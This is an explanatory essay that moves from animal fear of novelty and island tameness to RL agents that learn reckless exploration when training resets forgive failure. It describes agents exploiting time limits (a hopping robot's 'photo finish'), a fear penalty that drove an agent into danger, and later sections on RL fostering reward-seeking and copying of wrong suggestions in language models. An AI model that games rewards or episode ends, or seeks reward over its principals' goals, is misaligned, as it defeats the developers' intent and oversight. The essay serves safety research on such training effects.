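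Fear then spreads across the map to things that resemble the original danger. A rat that falls ill after eating one food may later avoid another that smells similar. Each bad experience creates a region of feared things around it, which is larger if the experience was severe or came early in life. A new object inside one of these regions frightens the animal, even though the object has never harmed it. As bad experiences accumulate, the regions cover more of the map, and the animal becomes wary of more new things.

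On this account, every object is more or less similar to things an animal already knows, so none is completely new to it. Dorfman and colleagues compare this to the Rorschach test, in which people see faces or moths in random inkblots.

Even insects generalise fear. In a 1999 experiment that the paper describes, fruit flies learned to avoid a pattern that came with dangerous heat. When the experimenters changed the background colour, normal flies still avoided the pattern, but flies without mushroom bodies, the brain structures that insects use for this kind of learning, did not.

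Young animals have broad inborn fears, for example of anything long that slithers, and they gradually learn from harmless encounters which of these things are safe. The original fear memory remains, however, and the fear can return later. An animal that always keeps its distance has no harmless encounters to learn from, so the hot stove effect could make its fear last long after the danger has gone.

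The model does not quantify these steps, so it cannot predict how many bad experiences make an animal generally wary. It also leaves out motivation. In a field study of wild rats, researchers found no fear of new food, and Dorfman and colleagues suggest the rats may have wanted the food enough to overcome their fear. A hungry animal and a fearless one can behave the same way, so an experimenter comparing two groups has to make sure both want the reward equally.

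### Separating inherited from learned caution

Dorfman and colleagues give four reasons why one population may be warier than another. The warier population may have had more or worse bad experiences, had fewer good experiences with frightening things, been born with stronger fears, or been born with a tendency to generalise more widely from each bad experience.

Birds that live in cities or at the edge of an invading population are usually less afraid of new things than others of their species. Selection may have favoured bold birds there, or the birds may have less to fear. To find out, Dorfman and colleagues propose raising animals from both populations in the same laboratory conditions. If the two groups still differ, the cause is probably a difference in inborn fear. If they do not, the experimenter gives both groups the same unpleasant experiences. If only one group then becomes warier,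 that suggests the groups differ in how widely they generalise. If both become equally warier, that suggests the wild populations differed because they had had different experiences.

Domesticated rats and birds are less afraid of new things than their wild relatives, even when both grow up in captivity under the same conditions, which suggests that inborn fears differ. *How to behave when marooned* (Gavriilidi, De Meester and colleagues, 2022), a review of animal behaviour on islands, describes a similar experiment in which the laboratory-born offspring of house mice from remote Gough Island in the South Atlantic were still bolder and more exploratory than mice from Maryland. By contrast, wild-caught deer mice from islands in Canada were less aggressive than mainland mice, but this difference disappeared in later generations, which suggests that experience caused it.

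Nobody has run the full set of tests on most populations, so we can't yet use the model to determine how much of their caution is inherited. The question also has no simple answer when animals inherit a way of learning. Two animals with the same inborn fears and the same bad experience may end up with very different levels of wariness if one generalises more widely from that experience. Selection over generations would then have set how strongly each animal reacts to its own experience, much as meta-training sets how an agent adapts to what it observes in a task.

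### What happens when predators disappear and return

Running away takes time and energy that an animal could spend on feeding. Where there are no predators, selection should therefore favour animals that run less. Islands often lack the predators found on the nearest mainland, and many island animals are tame.

Researchers usually measure tameness by flight initiation distance, which is how close a threat can get before the animal flees. Gavriilidi and colleagues describe a comparison of 66 lizard species in which this distance was shorter on islands further from the mainland. In laboratory tests, northern quolls (small carnivorous marsupials) from a predator-free Australian island were less wary than those from the mainland.

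Physical defences can weaken too. In *What Need for Speed?*, Semegen, Fornberg and colleagues (2025) measured the top speed of 526 Aegean wall lizards from 22 sites in Greece, using hand claps and a soft brush to make them run along a track. Lizards from places with cats or stone martens, which chase their prey, ran 32 per cent faster on average than lizards from islands with no predators. Lizards from islands with only snakes, rats or birds of prey ran at speeds in between. The presence of mammals that hunt lizards predicted speed better than the number of predator types did.

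Only three of the islands had no predators, and predator-free islands also tend to be small. Small populations can lose speed through inbreeding, so relaxed selection may not be the whole explanation. But lizards from these three islands also seemed unafraid of the people who caught and handled them, which fits the idea that they had lost their defences more generally.

Losing defences against predators becomes dangerous when a new predator arrives. This is an evolutionary mismatch, where a trait that suited past conditions does harm in new ones. Semegen and colleagues note that more than 60 per cent of recent recorded extinctions have been on islands, partly because of introduced predators. Feral cats alone are responsible for at least 48 documented extinctions of island species. Experience doesn't always correct the mismatch in time. Marine iguanas in the Galápagos flee from further away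 after encountering introduced predators, but still not from far enough to escape.

But living on an island does not always make animals tame. *High Antipredatory Efficiency of Insular Lizards* reports that when researchers chased whiptail lizards in north-western Mexico, 58.2 per cent of 146 lizards on seven islands escaped, compared with 14.4 per cent of 160 on the mainland peninsula. The island lizards generally fled earlier and faster. Cats lived on only some of the islands, and the paper's subtitle raises the possibility that the lizards had become wary because people collected too many of them.

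Defences can also last a long time. Alves-Nunes, Fellone and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming the phantoms of the past*, tested 47 pitvipers that had lived in captivity from birth. Twenty belonged to a mainland Brazilian species, and 27 to two closely related species from islands that rising seas cut off about 11,000 years ago. The researchers pushed a warm cloth opossum towards each snake 30 times, and on another day did the same from above with a stuffed owl. Both island species still had most of the defensive behaviours of their mainland relative, though they used them in different proportions. The golden lancehead fled from the opossum more than the other two species did, even though its island has no ground predators.

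Birds that may eat snakes live on both islands, which could explain why these defences persisted. Semegen and colleagues cite similar evidence from tammar wallabies, which keep their defences if even one predator species remains. Losing one kind of danger may therefore have much less effect than losing all of them. The snake study also included only eight snakes of one of the island species, and none of them flattened its body in defence.

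### When past danger helps and when it misleads

A calculation shows why past danger can either protect an animal from a new predator or mislead it. Suppose an animal meets an unfamiliar creature while feeding. If it leaves, it loses one meal. If it stays, it loses nothing if the creature is harmless, but a predator might kill it, so the average loss from staying near a predator is equivalent to 50 meals. The animal should leave whenever the creature has more than a 2 per cent chance of being a predator.

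The animal has to estimate that chance from its own past or its ancestors' past. Leaving is clearly right where one unfamiliar creature in ten has been dangerous, but staying is right on an island where only one in a thousand has been. When the first cat arrives, the island animal treats it like any other unfamiliar creature and keeps feeding.

Suppose the cat gives some warning by moving in a way that is ten times as common among predators as among harmless creatures. For the island animal, this raises the estimated chance of danger from 0.1 to about 1 per cent, which is still below 2 per cent, so the animal stays. It would leave only if the sign were at least 20 times as common among predators. The animal from the dangerous place would have left without any such sign.

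A dangerous past does not protect an animal from a new predator that looks harmless. If the predator's appearance is ten times as common among harmless creatures as among predators, the animal from the dangerous place lowers its estimate of the chance that the creature is a predator from 10 to about 1 per cent and does not flee, because it has learned to trust the signs this predator shows. Broad fears, such as a fear of anything long that slithers, are more useful here because they cover new species that share only a few features with familiar threats.

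Too much caution is also harmful. If the animal from the dangerous place moves to the safe island and leaves whenever it meets something unfamiliar, it loses 100 meals in 100 encounters, compared with an average of 5 if it stayed every time.

The calculation assumes that leaving works equally well against every predator, which is often untrue. A lizard's sprint is useful against a cat that chases it but less useful against a viper that strikes from hiding. An animal can therefore estimate the danger correctly and still choose the wrong defence, if that defence evolved against a different predator.

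### Approaching novelty and exploring it

An animal that approaches new things quickly does not necessarily explore them more. In *The temporal dependence of exploration on neotic style in birds*, O'Hara, Mioduszewska and colleagues (2017) tested this with four species from the crow family and five species of parrot. The birds learned to peck one of two pictures on a touchscreen for a reward. In two of the 16 trials in each session, a new picture replaced the one that earned nothing, so a bird could take a known reward or try something unfamiliar.

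The researchers sorted the birds into four groups by how much they hesitated at the start of the experiment compared with the end. All four groups chose new pictures about equally often over the 16 sessions, but at different times. The quickest birds explored most in the first quarter of the experiment, and the slowest in the last quarter. Overall, the timing depended on how hesitant the birds were, though several comparisons between individual groups were borderline. Young birds explored more than adults.

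The hesitant birds mainly needed time to get used to the situation, but a short test would have made them seem to have little interest in new things. An evaluator could misjudge an artificial agent in the same way by watching only its first few actions. But the touchscreen posed no danger, so we can't tell from this experiment whether hesitant birds would also catch up where exploring could hurt them.

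Interest in new things and fear of them can also evolve separately. Gavriilidi and colleagues describe a comparison of 61 parrot species in which island species explored new objects sooner and for longer than mainland species but were no less neophobic. This is probably because the traits serve different purposes. Exploring helps where food is scarce or changeable, as it often is on islands, while avoiding new things protects against poisoning and attack.

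Fast explorers may gather less information in some situations. In *Personality and Information Gathering in Free-Ranging Great Tits*, van Overveld and Matthysen (2013) temporarily removed food from feeding stations in the wild. In two summer experiments, young birds that had quickly explored an unfamiliar room came back to check the empty feeders less often than slow explorers did. There was no such difference in winter. A bird that keeps checking is more likely to notice when the food returns, so the slow explorers may have known more about a place that had changed.

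Patrick, Pinaud and Weimerskirch (2017), in *Boldness predicts an individual's position along an exploration–exploitation foraging trade‐off*, used satellite positioning to track 276 wandering albatrosses as they looked for food at sea. Bolder birds put more effort into searching for new patches of food, while shy birds made more thorough use of the patches they had found. Neither strategy led to more successful breeding. The study measured boldness by how strongly a bird reacted when a person approached, for instance by calling or standing up, rather than by how quickly it left a box, as with the roach.

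### Conditions that favour each type

Timid animals do best where danger is common and mainly threatens those that expose themselves, as it did for the female anoles on islands with predators. Hunting by people can have the same effect. *Harvest and natural predation shape selection for behavioural predictability* reports that male wild turkeys were less likely to survive if they tended to stay near open ground or habitat edges. Males that used these risky places more predictably were also less likely to survive, presumably because they were easier to find. Caution in such conditions therefore includes varying one's habits as well as avoiding dangerous places.

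Bold animals do best where predators are rare and food goes to those that search for it. They can also do well among predators if the extra food makes up for the extra danger, which may be why risk-taking wild animals lived slightly longer on average in the analysis by Moiron and colleagues. The benefit of boldness depends on how much food is available. *Personality, Foraging and Fitness Consequences in a Long Lived Seabird* found that bold female albatrosses had higher fitness over several years, especially in good years when the sea was unusually warm. In a single year, 2011, boldness had no detectable effect on breeding.

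Animals between the timid and bold extremes sometimes survive best. *Personality variation in a marine snail and heterogeneous selection in natural populations* compared mainland sites with many predators and island sites with few. Behaviour seemed to matter more for survival at the mainland sites. At one of them, snails that explored a moderate amount survived best, and snails that took more risks survived slightly better than those that took fewer. About 99 per cent of snails survived each month at all four sites, so a higher overall death rate cannot explain why behaviour seemed to matter more on the mainland. The kind of danger probably matters as well as the amount.

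When conditions change from year to year, bold and timid animals can both persist, as they do among great tits. If the level of danger differs between generations but stays much the same within one lifetime, learning caution is better than inheriting a fixed amount of it, because a young animal can adjust to the dangers it faces.

When the first mistake is usually fatal, however, caution has to be inborn or come from harmless warnings, such as the cues that Ferrari and colleagues gave their young fish. Zebrafish have both kinds of protection. They are born with an alarm response to the scent of injured zebrafish skin, so an attack on one fish can warn others nearby.

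## What agents learn when failure in training is never final

In the worked example of the unknown option, a failed attempt cost only half a coin, so an agent with a long lifetime was right to try an option that almost always fails. The same habit is dangerous when some failures are permanent.

### Adding ruin to the worked example

Suppose the unknown option comes in three kinds. In a fraction p of tasks, it pays 1 on every step. In a fraction q, the first try brings ruin, and the agent earns nothing on that step or any later one. In the remaining tasks it pays 0, and the agent goes back to the known option, which pays 0.5 per step. Trying the unknown option on the first step now earns an average of

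pT + (1 − p − q) × 0.5(T − 1)

An agent that never tries it earns 0.5T, so trying is worthwhile only when

p(T + 1) > 1 + q(T − 1)

With T = 99, a 10 per cent chance of ruin raises the threshold for p from 0.01 to 0.108.

Without ruin, a longer lifetime pushed the threshold towards zero. With q = 0.1, the threshold falls from 0.18 for 9 steps to 0.108 for 99 and 0.101 for 999, but never below 0.1. Over a long lifetime, a good option gains half a coin per step and ruin loses the same amount, so the agent should try the option only if it is more likely to be good than deadly.

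An agent whose training tasks had q = 0 will try the option when deployed where p = 0.05 and q = 0.1, because 0.05 is well above the threshold it learned. It averages 46.6 coins, compared with 49.5 if it left the option alone, and one time in ten it ends in ruin. The average is only 6 per cent lower, so a developer who watched only that figure might not notice the problem. If ruin also stopped the agent from doing later tasks, only about 35 per cent of such agents would still be running after ten tasks.

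### When ruin only restarts the task

Suppose instead that after ruin in training, the agent restarts the same task with its memory intact and T − 1 steps left. It then loses one step, as it would after any other failed try, so the formula no longer includes q. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.1, trying the option earns an average of 51.5 coins, so training favours trying it. The same policy earns an average of 46.6 coins when ruin is permanent.

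Resets that waste some time fall between free resets and permanent ruin. If the agent loses c steps before it can continue, trying is worthwhile when p(T + 1) > 1 + qc. A delay of 10 steps gives a threshold of 0.02, still far below the 0.108 for permanent ruin.

A designer could add a penalty for ruin, but a penalty below 20 coins would not change the best policy. With instant resets, trying the option comes out 2 coins ahead on average and leads to ruin one time in ten. If ruin were permanent, the agent would lose 49 coins in later earnings.

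Dying can still reduce an agent's reward even when training resets afterward. Many training methods credit an action only with rewards from its own episode, so an agent that dies early loses what it would have earned in the rest of that episode. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, compared this approach with one that also counts rewards from after "game over". They tested agents in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game full of deadly obstacles, and gave them a bonus for reaching unfamiliar scenes. When the bonus was the only reward, agents found more rooms if rewards after "game over" counted. When agents also earned the game's own points, the difference was smaller and the average score was nearly the same under both approaches.

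Burda and colleagues defend counting rewards that come after game over with the example of Alice, a video game player who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach a secret room. If she loses, she only has to replay the opening. An agent that counts no rewards after game over might be too cautious to try. This is a good argument about video games, but it assumes that Alice can play again.

After collecting all the points they could reliably get, the same agents often kept playing with dangerous objects, a habit that looks reckless. For instance, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stayed interesting because they were hard to reach and so remained rare in the agents' experience.

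Agents may learn to avoid failure even when restarting carries no penalty. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), the researchers removed the end-of-episode signal, which made death "just another transition" for an agent seeking novelty. The agents still avoided dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen many times. But boredom is a weak deterrent, and it would disappear if the start of the game were interesting. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that Atari games, where an agent can restart after failing, give it no strong incentive to explore carefully, whereas a robot that drives off a cliff may be unable to learn from the mistake.

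The mismatch arises because training and deployment have different rules. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) treats resets as a way to "forgive" mistakes during learning, and compares the learner with a policy that performs well without resets. By that standard, an agent that scores well only because its environment keeps being reset has not learned the task.

### How episode length and discounting change the price of ruin

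If credit stops at the end of an episode, a ruined agent loses at most the reward left in that episode. Suppose an agent that earns 0.5 coins per step finds a shortcut that gives one extra coin immediately but then ruins the agent 10 per cent of the time. With n steps left, the average loss is 0.05n coins, so the agent should take the shortcut if fewer than 20 steps remain. An agent trained on 10-step episodes would take it every time. In a machine with 10,000 steps of useful work ahead, the same choice would gain one coin and lose an average of 500.

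Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) describe an extreme case in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can wait, which gives no reward, or jump into a trap, which gives a reward of 1 and then −1 on every later step. If the agent can observe how much time is left, its best strategy is to wait until the last step and then jump, because the episode ends before any of the negative rewards arrive.

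Pardo and colleagues rewarded a simulated one-legged robot for hopping forward. When it could observe the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward at the end and fall, which they call a "photo finish". When the real task has no time limit, the remedy is to add an estimate of the reward that would have followed the cut-off. A robot trained this way on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps.

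In another of their tasks, a car waits behind a slow queue and earns a reward only if it reaches the exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward 50 per cent of the time. Overtaking does so 80 per cent of the time but causes a crash 10 per cent of the time. If the car is one place from the exit with one move left, it should overtake. With two moves left, it should wait first and overtake only if the queue doesn't move, which succeeds 90 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for overtaking at once. Agents that could observe the time learned to take more risks when less of it was left, as a hungry bird does near dusk.

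Discounting has a similar effect. If a reward counts for γ times as much with each step of delay, an agent that would earn 0.5 per step forever loses 0.5γ/(1 − γ) through ruin. This is 49.5 coins at γ = 0.99 but only 4.5 at γ = 0.9, so the first agent should refuse the shortcut and the second should take it. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues explain in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) that discounting by γ is equivalent to facing a 1 − γ chance of death on every step without discounting. An agent with γ = 0.9 therefore acts as if it will probably die soon whatever it does, so it gains little by avoiding ruin.

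But discounting also reduces the benefits of exploring. With an endless lifetime and q = 0.1, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the threshold for trying the unknown option from 0.108 to 0.173. Heavy discounting therefore encourages dangerous actions with immediate rewards and discourages those with delayed rewards.

Discounting can prepare an agent for danger it never met in training. Fedus and colleagues trained agents to choose between paths where the longer ones had larger rewards at the end. Only in the test could an agent die, with a risk at each step that varied from one episode to the next. Agents whose discounting matched the distribution of risks valued the paths almost correctly, with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for a single fixed γ. But the designers had to choose the right discounting in advance. The danger also depended only on how long the agent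 spent on a path, so this method would not help an agent recognise one particular deadly action.

A limit on losses has the same effect as a limit on time. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses agents that must stop when their budget reaches zero and never bear losses beyond it. In one example, an assistant has one answer left to give and a budget of 10 points, representing the user's remaining goodwill. A moderate answer gains 10 points with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, for an average gain of 7. An extreme answer gains 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise, for an average gain of 4.5. Because the assistant can lose at most 10 points and the user bears the rest, it values the answers at 8 and 9 respectively and gives the extreme one.

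In the same analysis, however, an agent with many rounds left has a reason to be cautious, because it would lose later rewards if it ran out of budget. Jarne Ornia and colleagues derived these results for agents that plan perfectly. The results therefore show which behaviour training rewards, but a trained agent might not fully learn it.

### Why the end of an episode teaches so little

After each step, many learning methods move their estimate of a state's value towards r + γV(s′), where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. If the episode ends there, V(s′) is zero. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) includes this zero value in its definition of a terminal state, but notes that the step into that state can carry a reward or penalty.

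Suppose an agent is rewarded only for reaching a distant goal. Until it has found the goal, every state has an estimated value of zero, so dying is no worse than wandering about. Dying becomes worse than surviving only once the agent is good enough to expect success. Before then, it can die thousands of times without learning to avoid whatever kills it.

The other rewards in an environment determine whether ending an episode is good or bad for the agent. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two simple test tasks in which an agent can keep moving between two states or end the episode. If every step gives a reward of +1, the agent should continue for as long as possible, and if every step gives −1, it should stop at once. A designer who adds a small penalty per step to make an agent hurry may therefore also give it a reason to die. An agent designed on the assumption that it will run forever may have no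 way to represent death at all. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that such an agent needs a termination signal, or a very low reward after it is switched off, to learn that permanent shutdown differs from a pause.

An agent can learn from the end of an episode when it has plenty of reward to lose. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022), a human supervisor stops the agent when its undesirable behaviour has built up, and the agent infers what the supervisor dislikes from the timing of these interruptions. This worked better than simply penalising each interruption.

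Agents can also forget what they have learned about danger. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found that agents tended to return periodically to catastrophic states, even in toy problems. Once an agent has learned to avoid a danger, it stops collecting experience of it, and later training can overwrite what it learned. To counter this, they trained a second network to predict whether a catastrophe was near and reduced the agent's reward accordingly.

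### An experiment with learned fear

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to teach an agent to fear death without having it die first. In a simulated street scene, the agent sees only what is in front of it and has up to 150 steps to reach a goal. It gets a reward only at the goal, and stepping into the road ends the episode with no penalty.

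The researchers recorded 38 short image sequences in which an agent approached the danger and 38 in which it moved elsewhere. They liken these to warnings from a parent. A network with a memory learned to tell the two kinds apart. While the agent explored, the network compared the agent's last three views with the remembered sequences and penalized the agent if the resemblance to danger passed a threshold. With a low threshold, even a slight resemblance brought a penalty. An earlier version of the method compared single images.

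| Set-up | Average episode length | Average reward from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 steps | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 61 steps | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 steps | 0.001 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 steps | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 steps | 0.001 |

Without fear, the agent never reached the goal in 1,000 training episodes, as expected if death and failure both earn zero. Fear of sequences lengthened episodes at the two lower thresholds, which suggests that agents avoided the road for longer. At the highest threshold, episodes were slightly shorter than without fear, although these agents found the goal more often than the others.

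The fear penalty backfired when the network based it on single images. The network penalized the agent almost all the time, by about half a point per step on average, so the agent did best by ending the episode quickly. It learned to walk into the danger the penalty was meant to keep it away from.

This is weak evidence that learned fear makes an agent useful, since even the best versions hardly ever reached the goal. Methods that start from a known good policy score about 0.77 in the same environment. The agents also learned their fear from examples of one danger, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent would be careful around a new one.

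### A guarantee that leads to destruction

Better exploration doesn't necessarily solve these problems, even though an agent that learned everything about its environment would know what to avoid. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that the exploration needed to guarantee asymptotic optimality can destroy or incapacitate an agent. An asymptotically optimal agent eventually does as well as possible from its current position, in every environment a computer program could simulate. This guarantee is quite modest, because an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal if it does as well as it can there.

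The proof first shows that such an agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it keeps getting chances to press a red button but stops after exactly five presses.

1. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the sixth press, and then pays the maximum reward for ever.
2. The agent never makes a sixth press, so it has the same experiences in both environments and behaves the same way in both.
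3. In the second environment, it passes up the maximum reward for ever, so it never becomes optimal there.
4. This contradicts the guarantee, which covers every computable environment.

The same reasoning rules out any other final number of presses, so the agent must press the button infinitely often. The argument also applies to any computable plan, of any length, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma. They prove another version for agents that become optimal only on average over time, and this version covers situations that recur with some steady frequency.

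If each press has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the agent, the agent has at most about a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving 5,000 presses, and no chance of surviving an unlimited number. It can avoid destruction only if it stops getting opportunities to press. The theorem's conclusion is therefore that, with probability 1, the agent either is destroyed or loses the ability to be destroyed.

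The third step relies on the paper's "No Heaven" assumption that nothing the agent does in the real environment leads to near-maximal reward forever. An agent already getting such rewards would lose almost nothing by ignoring the button. The assumption still allows occasional maximal reward and seems reasonable for most real settings.

Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that can no longer be destroyed as "incapacitated", because an agent free to act in the real world can nearly always find a way to destroy itself. But an agent in permanently safe surroundings would also meet this condition. The theorem rules out only an agent that always remains at risk of destruction but is never destroyed, not safety in general.

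In a small experiment, three agents of this type explored a 10-by-10 grid in which each square had a 20 per cent chance of holding a permanent trap. They considered traps possible from the start, but kept exploring until they fell into one. Another agent did better by leaving its exploration to a mentor who knew where the traps were.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem applies only to agents with the guarantee, and a Bayes-optimal agent need not have it. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5, while the second gives 0 at first and may switch permanently to 1 at an unknown time. The agent assigns a 50 per cent probability to the switch never happening and most of the rest to an early switch. Future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, and totals are scaled so that the best possible is 1. At the start, trying the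 second action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the second action still gives no reward at step 100, a later try is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying it.

The theorem doesn't apply to this agent, but the agent also loses the guarantee. If the second action starts giving reward at step 10,000, the agent will never find out. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, though he worried about what he might be missing.

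The escape is less reassuring for meta-trained agents. They tend to approach Bayes-optimal behaviour for their training tasks, which doesn't force them to try everything, but the agent in the worked example was also Bayes-optimal for its training tasks and still ended in ruin one time in ten. An agent that eventually stops exploring can still make a mistake on its first try. The theorem also describes unlimited time and gives no rate, so a developer can't use it to estimate how likely an agent is to destroy something in its first thousand tasks.

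Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising children. Parents let a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck, and the child meanwhile learns which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. Training with resets similarly protects the agent, but unless it also includes warnings or penalties, the agent learns only that its training environment was safe.

### Few direct tests

A direct test would train agents on many tasks in which unfamiliar options are harmless, freeze their weights, and then move the agents to tasks in which some unfamiliar options do permanent damage. Very few experiments like this appear to exist. When Moeini, Kwon and colleagues wrote *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they knew of no earlier work on the safety of agents that adapt in context.

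Their own experiments tested agents on familiar hazards in new places. In one, an agent searched a 9-by-9 grid for a goal but could not see it or any of the 25 obstacles. Obstacles and goals were mostly near the centre in training and near the edges in the test. Agents trained with their method reached the goal more often and hit fewer obstacles from one episode to the next. But agents had already been penalised for hitting obstacles in training, and could always continue afterwards.

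One of the comparison methods gave a more worrying result. It trained agents to imitate the learning histories of other agents, including how those agents had reduced their costs. In a harder version of the search, with simulated robots, the imitating agents got better at reaching the goal in the new layouts but no safer. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, warn more generally that an agent that respects a safety limit in training may break it when conditions change.

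Two other experiments come close to testing how meta-trained agents handle a kind of danger that was absent from training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts* (2020), agents had to reach new targets without entering forbidden zones. Standard meta-trained networks did worse than a version with an added "instinct" network that stayed fixed during the agent's lifetime. The targets were new, but the experiment didn't test a new kind of danger. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) found that agents with perfect records in their training environments could fail dangerously in unseen ones. These agents were not meta-trained, so they had never learned how to adapt to a new task.

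In the earlier marble experiments, agents applied a learned preference for novelty to a new colour, but no marble could end a run. The prediction that training in a harmless environment leads to ruin in other environments therefore rests mainly on calculation, and each supporting experiment tests only part of it.

Better tools for a direct test are starting to appear. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (September 2026) has a setting from 0 to 1 that controls how severe and widespread irreversible states are in eight robot manipulation tasks. Its designers built it for robots that learn without resets, and they note that existing benchmarks do not vary reversibility. With a similar control, researchers could meta-train two groups of agents on the same tasks, make failure permanent for only one group, and then count how often each group ruins a task it has never seen.

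## How reinforcement learning shapes exploration in language-model agents

Most developers reward a language model for finishing tasks rather than for exploring, and its exploration habits change as a side effect. An equation from evolutionary biology describes how such side effects build up.

### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the same equation for a model in training, with the model's possible outputs in place of animals. Each output has a trait score s, which might be 1 if the agent read a file before editing it and 0 if it did not. A training step multiplies the probability of each output by some factor ω. The average score, T, then changes by

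ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The first term is a covariance, which is positive when outputs with the trait gain probability at the expense of outputs without it. The second term measures changes in the scores themselves. It is zero for any trait that an observer can score from the output alone, because the same text gets the same score before and after training.

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a coding task, and only passing the tests earns reward. In four attempts it tries an unfamiliar command, and three of those pass. Three of the other six pass as well. If the training step makes each passing attempt 1.2 times as likely and each failing one 0.7 times as likely, the share of attempts with an unfamiliar command rises from 40 per cent to

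(3 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.7) / 10 = 43 per cent

The reward had no term for unfamiliar commands. Their share rose because attempts that included one passed more often than attempts without one. If both kinds of attempt had passed half the time, the share would have stayed at 40 per cent.

The equation is true by definition, so it always gives the right total, but it doesn't explain why a trait goes along with reward. The habit of trying unfamiliar commands spreads if such a command solved the problem, but it also spreads if the agent solved the problem by reading the instructions carefully and happened to try the command in the same attempts.

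### Traits that rise without being rewarded

Soubki and colleagues call this second case trait hitchhiking. They compare it to the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959. Belyaev selected only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and curled tails.

The researchers first simulated the process with 512 prompts, each with 16 possible answers. Every answer had a hidden quality that set its chance of earning reward. Some answers also had a trait that did not affect the reward. Depending on the run, this trait was more common among good answers, more common among bad ones, or unrelated to quality. Training used GRPO, a common method that samples a group of answers to one prompt and makes those with above-average reward more likely.

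Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common when good answers had it more often than bad ones, and less common when the reverse was true, although the reward rule never changed. A trait that no answer had could not spread. When every answer in a group earns the same reward, GRPO has no signal to learn from in that group, so tasks that an agent always passes or always fails don't directly change its habits.

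The next test used a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included an answer that another person had supposedly suggested. Only correct answers earned reward, whether or not they matched the suggestion. The suggestions were right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. Soubki and colleagues then changed wrong suggestions and measured how often the model's answer changed to match.

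Suggestions that had been right 10 or 25 per cent of the time had almost no influence by the end of training. When they had been right 75 per cent of the time, two of three runs produced a model that followed nearly every wrong suggestion. The same happened in two of three runs at 90 per cent and one of three at 50 per cent. Which runs learned to copy at these three rates was a matter of chance. Copying was never the best policy, because a model trained without suggestions learned to answer 99 per cent of the questions correctly, whereas copying a suggestion that is right 75 per cent of the time earns only 75 per cent of the reward.

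The equation, estimated from samples of the model's answers, matched the average measured change to within 0.016. Since the equation can't be wrong, the match mainly shows that a modest number of samples is enough to estimate it. In another test, the researchers tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model as it trained on word problems. Features initially more active in correct answers generally became more active, while those more active in wrong answers became less active. Most of the change in feature activity came within the first five of 20 updates, but accuracy kept improving after that.

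The researchers present the equation as a way to explain past changes, not to forecast future ones, because the link between a trait and reward can change during training. They did not test exploration or risk-taking, but the derivation works for any trait that an evaluator can score. An agent's readiness to try unfamiliar tools should therefore rise as long as attempts using them earn more reward than its other attempts at the same task. Any damage those attempts cause will not slow the rise unless it lowers the reward.

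### Why varied training favours strategies that work everywhere

Training on many kinds of task, so that no single shortcut works for long, may not prevent bad habits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, which means working out what will score well and doing that.

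A simplified calculation shows how training in many environments can favour reward-seeking over local habits. Suppose training has 1,000 updates, and each update multiplies the frequency of any rewarded behaviour by 1.01 relative to unrewarded behaviour. A local habit, such as always editing the same settings file, earns reward in only one environment. Reward-seeking earns reward in every environment but starts a thousand times rarer. If all the updates come from one environment, both behaviours gain equally and reward-seeking stays a thousand times rarer. If the updates are split evenly across 100 environments, each local habit gains from only ten updates while reward-seeking gains from all 1,000, and reward-seeking ends up about 19 times as common as each local habit.

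This assumes that strengthening a strategy in one environment strengthens it fully in the others, which may not be true of real models. Similarly, in an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is varied enough. In experiments with OpenAI, Apollo Research found that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking over the course of training.

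Reinforcement learning across varied environments strengthens whichever general strategies earn reward in most of them. Those strategies could include looking around before acting or trying another route after every refusal, so variety alone does not make an agent careful or reckless.

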